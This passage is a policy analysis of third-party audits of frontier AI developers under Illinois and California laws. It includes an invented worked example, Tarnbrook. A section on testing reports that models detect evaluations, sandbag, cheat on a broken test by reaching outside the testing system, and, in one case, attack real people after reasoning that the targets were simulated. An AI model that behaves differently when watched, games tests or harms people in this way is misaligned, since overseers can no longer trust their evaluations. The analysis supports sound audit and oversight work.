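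Some duties are easier to benchmark than others. An auditor can measure how long a platform took to answer reports, but judging whether its measures against a risk to elections were "effective" would require estimating what would have happened without them. The rules nevertheless ask for reasonable assurance on every duty, as in a SOC 2 examination. Auditors will be tempted to do a management-system audit instead, checking that the platform has a process for assessing the risk and a list of measures.

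A platform receives a negative overall opinion on its legal duties if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one of them. Suppose an auditor examines 60 duties and a platform has a 97% chance of passing each one independently. The chance that it passes all 60 is 0.97<sup>60</sup>, or about 16%, so about five out of six such platforms would get a negative opinion. The overall opinion does not distinguish between a platform that published its user numbers a week late and one that ignored a serious risk to children, so readers have to check each conclusion.

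The Commission enforces these duties itself and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if the auditor reached a positive conclusion. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before platforms published their first audit reports that November. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, faults in its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The audits may be most useful as a source of leads for an agency that can investigate for itself, which is how the FTC eventually used Protiviti's report.

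The first platforms to come under the rules, in August 2023, have now been due for three yearly audits. If a conclusion changes from negative to positive from one year to the next, readers should compare the benchmarks in the two reports, because the platform may have started answering complaints faster or may have given the auditor something easier to test, as Facebook did after 2013.

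## Auditing a frontier AI developer against its own framework

Illinois will soon require AI developers to set their own benchmarks and pay an auditor to check whether they met them, much as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

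The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed that compute threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

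The Act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

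### What the auditor has to check

Section 10 of the Act contains both the developer's main duties and the audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, the developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it "approaches" ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model reaches them;
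3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model counts as substantially modified;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
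9. governing itself so that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The auditor reports on compliance with the whole of Section 10. Most of the work is checking whether the developer kept its own promises, but Section 10 also contains duties that the legislature wrote:

| Duty | How an auditor could check it |
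|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Compare the publication time with the first customer request in the server logs |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Compare saved copies of the public page with the internal editing history |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Look for assessments in the company's files that it never summarized |
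| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Compare public statements with internal test results |
| Redact published documents only where necessary, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety | Read the unredacted versions |

Some important duties fall outside the required audit because they are in other sections of the law. For example, Section 15 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The auditor has to check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but does not have to check whether it reported them to the state on time.

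The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations for preventing them. An Illinois auditor who returns for a second year may therefore be auditing their own advice, which the ISO rules are meant to prevent. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough authority. DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define "internal controls".

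The Act also doesn't specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. Since the framework and audit duties begin on the same day, a developer could commission an audit in January 2028 that covers only a few weeks and would provide little more assurance than a Type 1 report. Twelve months would be a sensible period, and readers should check the audit's dates first.

### Standards, competence and independence

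The auditor must work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To an American accountant, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the rules for auditing financial statements, which offer little help in deciding whether a company tested a model properly. The AICPA's attestation standards fit better, since they cover other subjects and include a standard on compliance with laws and contracts. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, reserve the work for accountants, or specify how certain the auditor must be. Two developers could therefore get audits of very different depth, and readers would have to compare the descriptions of methodology that each report must contain.

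Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brings in a few AI researchers or a technical institute that has learned to audit might qualify. Illinois will not license or register auditors. The developer decides who is competent, and the attorney general could presumably challenge that choice later.

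Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. That clearly rules out owning shares, but it is less clear whether it rules out an auditor that depends on the developer's sales. Suppose a consulting firm earns $200 million a year helping businesses install the developer's models. It would lose money if an unfavorable report put customers off, even though it owns no part of the developer. Illinois has no equivalent to the Digital Services Act's limits on the related services an auditor may provide and the number of consecutive years it may serve.

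The developer pays the auditor. It is not allowed to make the fee depend on the results, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The Act makes auditors more visible than in most schemes, because the report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. If the developer leaves the names in the published copy, readers can see who led an audit that missed something obvious.

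### Access and redaction

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This requirement is broad, but it does not expressly include interviewing staff or testing a model, so a careful auditor would write both into the contract.

To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for a document that explains how to bypass a safeguard against biological weapons. But an auditor who leaves with no notes can't show a reviewer how they reached their conclusions, and a second auditor can't repeat the work. A workable compromise would be to keep the auditor's files on a computer at the developer's office that only the auditor can unlock.

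Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing what was redacted.

State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full text. The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain it sometimes, since the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold from public records requests. Officials might get these documents through a lawsuit, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the attorney general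 may first have to decide whether to sue based on a report with the most damaging parts redacted.

The following year's auditor offers some protection, because the right to unredacted materials should extend to the previous audit report. If the developer redacted an embarrassing finding that contained no secrets, the new auditor can report the redaction as a breach of Section 10.

### Whether the framework has to be adequate

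Crowell & Moring describes the Illinois audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", but the Act requires only an audit of compliance, and a developer can comply by describing a poor approach and following it. For example, a statement that the company consults outside experts "when we judge it useful" counts as a description of its approach to outside assessment, and a danger threshold set far above anything its models can do still counts as a defined threshold.

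Section 10 uses the word "adequacy" only in the fourth of the ten matters, where the developer describes how it reviews its own safeguards before deployment. As in ISO/IEC 27001, management judges whether the protection is good enough, and the auditor checks that management made that judgment.

A determined auditor can still partly assess whether a framework is adequate. The Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of good intentions without procedures would not qualify. The assessment of internal controls can reasonably cover whether they are good enough to make staff follow the framework, but not whether following it would keep people safe.

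The ban on misleading statements goes further because it can require the auditor to assess actual risk. Suppose a developer writes that its safeguards make catastrophic misuse "extremely unlikely", although its own testers bypassed them in an afternoon. The auditor would have to compare the claim with the test results and decide whether it was materially misleading. However, the ban does not cover a reasonable statement made in good faith, and a developer can avoid this assessment by claiming very little.

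Other proposals would have outside reviewers judge adequacy directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis, describes a draft federal law from June 2026 under which licensed organizations would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer complies with it. The same month, Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk report and state whether it disagrees with the developer's estimate of the risk. Congress has not passed the federal draft. If it passes a law with audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state can let developers follow that law instead of its own.

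There is a reasonable case for starting with adherence, because auditors already know how to check whether a company ran a test before a certain date, while experts still disagree about how much testing is enough. But under the Act, developers can be penalized for failing to follow their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to violate than precise ones.

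### Twelve deployments and one deviation

Tarnbrook, an invented AI developer, has published the following commitment. As is common, it requires safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold.

> Before we deploy a frontier model, we test its ability to help with biological weapons. If it scores 60 or more out of 100, we deploy it only with safeguards that block at least 98% of the requests in our misuse test set. The chief safety officer approves each deployment in writing after seeing the results.

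The auditor first has to decide whether this is a suitable criterion. It is clearly relevant to catastrophic risk, and the two figures make it measurable, provided that Tarnbrook cannot switch to an easier test during the year. Its objectivity is more doubtful, because the team that builds the safeguards also writes the misuse test set and could fill it with requests that are easy to block. The commitment is also incomplete. It leaves out models that Tarnbrook uses only internally, so the auditor must look for another commitment that covers them. Readers can see the figures but not the test questions, which would be dangerous to publish. Before going further, the auditor should get Tarnbrook to commit in writing to specific versions of both tests and to name the people who can change them.

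None of this shows that 98% is enough. If a user rewords a dangerous request 50 times and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, and Tarnbrook may ban the user after the third attempt, but a safeguard that meets the commitment could still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

The auditor then gathers evidence for each deployment:

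| Question | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the list of deployments complete? | Tarnbrook's list, compared with the models named on customers' bills | Somebody left out a "minor" update |
| Did Tarnbrook test the model it deployed? | A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken from the test records and again from the production servers | The test used an earlier version |
| Is the capability score right? | The model's answers, which the auditor's own experts score again | The testers made little effort to bring out what the model could do |
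| Did the safeguards block 98%? | The original results, and a repeat of the test on the live system | Engineers loosened the safeguards after launch |
| Did the chief safety officer see the results first? | The time of the approval and the time the officer opened the results | The approval was a formality |

Tarnbrook made twelve deployments during the year. If one of them broke the rules, a random sample of three, a typical size for a monthly control, would miss it 75% of the time. There are only twelve, and a single bad one could contribute to a disaster, so the auditor should test them all.

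Eleven of them followed the commitment. The other was a faster version of an existing model, which Tarnbrook deployed on May 14. Under the framework's own definition, it had changed enough to count as a new model. But the product team had classed it as a minor update, so nobody tested it, and the chief safety officer never saw it. The safety team noticed on May 22 and ran the tests. The model scored 63, and the safeguards blocked 965 of 1,000 requests when they should have blocked at least 980. Engineers fixed this on June 2. The auditor might report:

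> Tarnbrook deployed one of twelve models without the required test or approval. The model exceeded the capability threshold, and its safeguards did not meet the 98% requirement for 19 days. The product team had classified the model as a minor update, and nobody outside the team reviewed that decision. We recommend that the safety team confirm every such classification before deployment.

This covers the deviation, the reason for it and a recommendation. In the assessment of internal controls, the auditor should add that the release process has a design failure, because it lets a product team exempt its own model from testing. Tarnbrook probably also broke the rule that a transparency report for a new model must summarize the risk assessments, because it had none to summarize on May 14.

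Whether Tarnbrook "substantially complied" is a matter of judgment, because the Act defines neither that phrase nor "material". The count of eleven out of twelve is a poor guide when one deployment may reach millions of people, and what happened during the 19 days is a better one. If the logs show no serious attempt to get help with a weapon, the auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance overall and still report the deviation as material. If the chief safety officer had known about the missing test on May 14 and let the launch go ahead, a finding of substantial compliance would be very hard to defend.

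The public might learn less, because Tarnbrook could black out the score of 63 and the 965 blocked requests, arguing that publishing them would help attackers choose a target. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company the Act covers takes in more than $1 million a day, so embarrassment is likely to be a bigger deterrent than the fine.

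### If the developer rewrites the commitment first

Now suppose that on April 20, with the launch approaching, Tarnbrook replaces its commitment with this one:

> We assess frontier models for biological risk at appropriate points and apply safeguards proportionate to that risk.

Everything else happens as before.

| What happened | Original commitment | Rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook tested the model eight days after deploying it | Deviation | No deviation if May 22 was an "appropriate" point |
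| The safeguards blocked 96.5% of requests | Deviation | No deviation if that was "proportionate" |
| The chief safety officer did not approve the deployment | Deviation | Nothing to report |

The model is as dangerous as before, but the audit report could now be clean. Facebook got the same result after PwC's 2013 finding by changing what the control required.

Tarnbrook has to publish the new wording with a justification, but the justification need not be convincing, and no official has to approve the change. Because the limit for publishing is 30 days, Tarnbrook could wait until May 20, and the public would still see the old promise on the day of the launch. The Act does not specify which version applies in between. Because it requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, the better reading is that each deployment must follow the version that was public that day, and auditors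 should test it against that version.

The new wording is not measurable, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about what is "appropriate". An accountant working under the attestation standards should therefore decline to give an opinion on it as it stands. Tarnbrook's staff must also use some internal rule to decide when to run a test, and it may well contain a number. An auditor can ask for that rule and audit against it.

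The Act sets only the minimum contents of the report, so the auditor can also print the old and new commitments side by side. This would be fair to developers who change their frameworks for good reasons. A test that every new model passes with a score of 95 no longer distinguishes between them, and replacing it with a harder one is an improvement. Readers who see both versions can usually tell that kind of change from Tarnbrook's.

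### California's voluntary audits

California came close to requiring these audits first. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Illinois copied much of its text. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly audits of developers against their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow (*SB 53*, 2025). The final law has no audit requirement. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, opposed SB 53 as a whole.

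State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as it stood in July 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The "advanced" standards would have included criteria for whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. Auditors could then have assessed a developer against criteria it had not written. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity.

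On August 24, lawmakers removed the commission and the state-written standards from the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, but it does not require any company to hire one.

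Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors, which are stricter than those in Illinois in several ways:

- They may not audit systems or controls that they helped design or operate.
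- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.
- Their reports must disclose any material gaps in the access or evidence they had.
- Anyone can report their misconduct to the state, which can remove them from the register.

Licensed accountants who follow the AICPA's standards count as meeting the independence and reporting rules. The report must state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, so this is also mainly an audit of adherence.

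The California and Illinois rules on audit documents could conflict. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their conclusions for ten years, while Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing anything. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Crowell & Moring. An audit of such a framework might fall under both the California and Illinois rules, and the developer and auditor would have to agree on where to keep the documents.

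Supporters of the California bills mostly argued that somebody has to establish who is qualified. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that no reliable standards existed for who may test advanced AI. Industry groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 had similarly called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books and stake their reputations on the result. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop the firm from approving them, and financial auditors at least have detailed accounting rules to apply.

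The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. It also pointed out that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent check of an auditor's methods. This criticism is fair because a state designation could make a weak auditor look credible. The group's preferred alternatives, risk management programs and impact assessments, are less persuasive because companies carry them out themselves, and outsiders would still have to take their word for the results.

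The Business Software Alliance's most specific objection to SB 813 concerns lawsuits over harm from AI systems. In these cases, an audit performed under a standard "identified" through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The group warned that nobody knows how a standard becomes "identified", and that companies might feel they have to buy audits to defend themselves. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit is no evidence of negligence. The July version had referred to standards that the commission would publish, which a judge could have looked up. Removing the commission, a change the group welcomed, made it less clear which standards qualify. A court may now have to decide how much a favorable audit should count when the company wrote the commitments the auditor tested.

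## What carries over to frontier AI certification and what must be added

Tarnbrook's auditor can check in an afternoon whether the chief safety officer approved a launch before it happened. Checking whether the biological weapons test behind that approval would have detected a dangerous model is much harder. SOC 2 and ISO auditors routinely verify that approvals took place, but they rarely assess whether a test like this one works.

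### What auditors already know how to test

| Part of a frontier AI framework | Closest thing in a SOC 2 or ISO audit | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting who can copy a model's weights | Comparing open accounts with the payroll | Well |
| Reporting safety incidents on time | Comparing an incident log with the dates of the notices | Well, once the developer has defined an incident |
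| Approval before a launch | Comparing the times of the approval and the release | Well |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Penetration testing, which SOC 2 auditors normally leave to others | Partly |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Nothing close | Poorly |
| Setting a danger threshold | An ISO risk limit, which certifiers can hardly challenge | Poorly |

An auditor with little knowledge of AI could find, for example, that 40 people can copy a model's weights and that six of them have left the company. But controls that stop a former employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a real attack by such a service might succeed even if a simulated one fails. They also warn that a developer can protect its public product well while leaving its training computers exposed. Developers' SOC 2 reports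 mostly cover products, so an auditor who reuses their scope would miss this problem.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a developer's commitments into controls that an auditor can test. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

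An accountant could test all of these controls now. However, the two people could hold every meeting and still fail to notice that users had found a way around the safeguards. The controls make it more likely that somebody will keep the safety case up to date and correct, but only an expert who reads it can tell whether it is accurate.

Few firms are skilled in both compliance reviews and AI. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. They suggest that the two kinds of firm work together, perhaps with one hiring the other as a subcontractor. The contract should state which firm is responsible for the conclusion, because otherwise each may assume that the other checked the difficult part.

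### Why the rest is harder

Accountants know from many past intrusions that leaving a former employee's account open is dangerous. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. Tarnbrook requires safeguards once a model scores 60 on its biological weapons test, but there is no record of past attacks from which to judge whether the threshold should be 40, 60 or 80.

These thresholds are still unsettled, and developers are changing them themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds updated since the previous report for two dangers: models that automate AI research and models that help develop new biological or chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes.

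Near-misses can partly make up for this. An auditor might learn more about a safeguard from a year of incident reports than from a single test. Still, Brundage and colleagues note that the science of AI safety is young, whereas food safety inspectors can draw on more than a century of research.

Models also change between audits. Even if the weights stay the same, a developer may loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. An audit report that was accurate for the earlier setup can then mislead readers about the current one.

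### Models that notice they are being tested

Unlike a database, an AI model sometimes behaves differently because it is being examined, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

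The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

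This can make a large test much less informative than it appears. Suppose an auditor runs a model through 1,000 scenarios, and the model would misbehave in 1% of them if it never suspected a test. The auditor would almost certainly see at least one case of misbehavior. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only 40 runs can reveal misbehavior, and the chance of seeing any falls to 33%.

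That assumption is pessimistic, because a model may suspect it is being tested and act no differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this suspicion affects a model's choices. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the company's documentation for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. An auditor would need to know whether those choices made the model look safer and by how much, but as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of either.

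Apollo Research has already faced this problem as an outside evaluator. It tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehavior, but the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think its results provided much evidence about the model's alignment. An accountant would call this a disclaimer, and it was more useful than a clean result would have been. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the relevant passage from Anthropic's documentation.

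A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also become an excuse for bad behavior. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An auditor should therefore not let a developer dismiss a failed test by claiming that the model knew the situation wasn't real.

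XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If these two organizations can't settle the question, an auditor with a few weeks and less access is unlikely to settle it.

A related problem is that scores on capability tests can misrepresent what a model can do. AISI describes a hacking test that staff had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. A score overstates a model's ability at the intended task if the model cheats successfully, and understates it if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor therefore has to read samples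 of the model's work as well as the scores.

More realistic tests help. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in the standard version of the software. An auditor could also compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its real work, where there is no test to detect. At a minimum, the audit report should give the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test and state whether it behaved differently in those runs.

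Evaluators often look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. The previous record among the models AISI tested was about six minutes. In May, AISI published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might get worse. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

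### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they require the auditor to disclose what the audit could have missed.

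| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents, and abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Also detailed records, interviews across the company, and models with their safeguards removed | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
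| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but gave early and late 2027 as possible dates if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, $1 million is 0.2% of the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold, so cost is a weak reason for a large developer to stop at level 1.

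At level 1, as in the audits that misled people about Equifax and PIP, the auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust. The audit also covers only one system. A developer may have dozens of others, including research models and special versions for particular customers, and the one it offers for audit may be the best behaved. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

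Illinois does not specify a level, and an auditor there who only reads documents might not reach level 1. Developers could easily fix this by stating the level in the contract and the published summary.

A high level does not make the criteria stricter. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that Tarnbrook had kept a promise, even if the promise was worthless. This is why Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond a developer's own claims.

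### Minimum criteria from outside

A legislature or standards body could set minimum requirements for every framework, and auditors would check each framework against them before checking whether the developer followed it. Brundage and colleagues describe the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system" as hardly worth verifying. They want auditors to use industry best practices too, including informal ones, but do not recommend who should write the binding rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

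The Business Software Alliance considers it too early for a state to build such a system. Audit methods differ with the type of AI, the risk and the purpose of the assessment, and official approval could favor particular methods before anyone knows which work best. The group prefers international standards, and notes that the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has already published more than 20. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that frontier AI has no criteria that are both accepted and sufficiently detailed, and that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months.

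This is a strong argument against writing a number such as Tarnbrook's 98% into law, but a much weaker one against requirements about the form of a commitment. The law could require a framework to state a measurable threshold, identify the version of the test, cover models that only staff use, and specify what happens when a model crosses that threshold. These requirements would not go out of date when somebody invents a better test.

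Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who want to improve their frameworks voluntarily replace optional consultation clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation. In 2025, Anthropic's framework contained one such optional clause, which provided that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A company complies with a clause like this whether or not it consults anyone, but if the clause sets a condition, an auditor can check whether the condition arose and whether the consultation took place.

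The Illinois audits will start in 2028 whether or not international standards have provided better criteria by then, and the existing ISO standard for AI management lets each organization set its own thresholds. A few requirements of form, with a date for revising them, seem better than either a detailed rulebook or no requirements at all.

### An opinion on adequacy

The auditor could give an opinion on adequacy as well as adherence. Tarnbrook's auditor might write that the company met its 98% requirement in eleven of twelve deployments, but that 98% is too low to stop a patient attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor examine the developer's safety case and state whether the evidence supports the developer's view of the risk. Homewood and colleagues call this an adequacy review and keep it separate from their proposed compliance review.

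There are good reasons to begin with compliance alone. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from management. An audit also gives the board of directors information that does not come from the executives it supervises. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so proof that a rival is keeping its safeguards would remove one excuse for dropping their own.

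Most of this evidence comes from other industries, but the benefits are plausible. Compliance audits would also train auditors and reveal which commitments nobody can measure. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list those commitments at the end, which would show where to start revising the framework.

People may mistake "complied with its safety framework" for "safe". Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can give false comfort if the reviewer wrongly passes a developer, and can become box-ticking if commitments are so vague that almost any behavior satisfies them. A correct opinion can also mislead. If Tarnbrook weakens its commitment and then keeps it, the auditor is right to pass the company, but someone who reads in a newspaper that Tarnbrook passed its safety audit will be more reassured than the facts justify.

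An opinion on adequacy would reduce this problem but could create a similar one. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and an audit firm's signature could make one side's guess look like an established fact. Auditors should therefore be free to conclude that they cannot tell whether a framework is adequate. They could also give opinions on parts of a framework, since it is easier to show that a safeguard fails under repeated attempts to bypass it than to estimate a model's total risk.

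Until auditors can assess well whether a developer's framework is adequate, the first page of every compliance report should state that the auditor did not assess this. Adding the statement would take no extra work, and if a developer objected to it, readers would have a reason to want it included.

### Tests that the auditor chooses

Tarnbrook's safeguards team wrote the misuse questions that its own safeguards had to block. An auditor using a different 1,000 questions might find that the safeguards blocked only 91%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide what to measure, how to bring out a model's abilities and what counts as a failure, instead of only confirming the developer's chosen method.

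An auditor's test works only if the developer doesn't learn the questions in advance or train the model on them afterward. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to look at or keep the auditor's test data without consent, and that auditors put distinctive markers in the data to detect whether a model was trained on it. Auditors should also write down their questions and standards for success before seeing any results, or they could adjust the test until it gives a convenient answer.

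Penetration testing shows that companies can accept this kind of scrutiny. Testers work under agreed rules and help the company fix what they find. Frontier AI audits are most like penetration testing when they cover safeguards against misuse, which an auditor can test by trying to get the model to help with something dangerous.

But if every auditor invents its own test, readers cannot compare developers, and a developer can hire the auditor with the easiest one. Outside evaluators also put in a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, according to Brundage and colleagues, so they may fail to bring out an ability the model has. An auditor should therefore repeat the developer's test and add another. If either test reveals a danger, the developer should have to respond, even if the other does not.

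Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to address dangers that arise inside the company during development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

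Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from the idea, but its argument about timing is sound. The drawback is that embedding weakens an evaluator's independence, because somebody who spends two years with the developer's engineers will find it hard to write that they were careless. A developer could have embedded evaluators gather evidence all year and have a separate auditor, who has not worked alongside the staff, give the opinion.

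### Findings that expire

Tarnbrook releases a model about once a month. If an audit takes four months, Tarnbrook may have released four more models by the time the report appears. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the finding lapse or drop to a lower status when any condition changes.

Some findings would stay valid longer than others. An auditor might review the chief safety officer's authority once or twice a year, retest safeguards at each major release, and use software to watch for changes in settings between releases. ISO certification and aviation already have milder versions of this, since organizations must keep meeting the requirements after certification.

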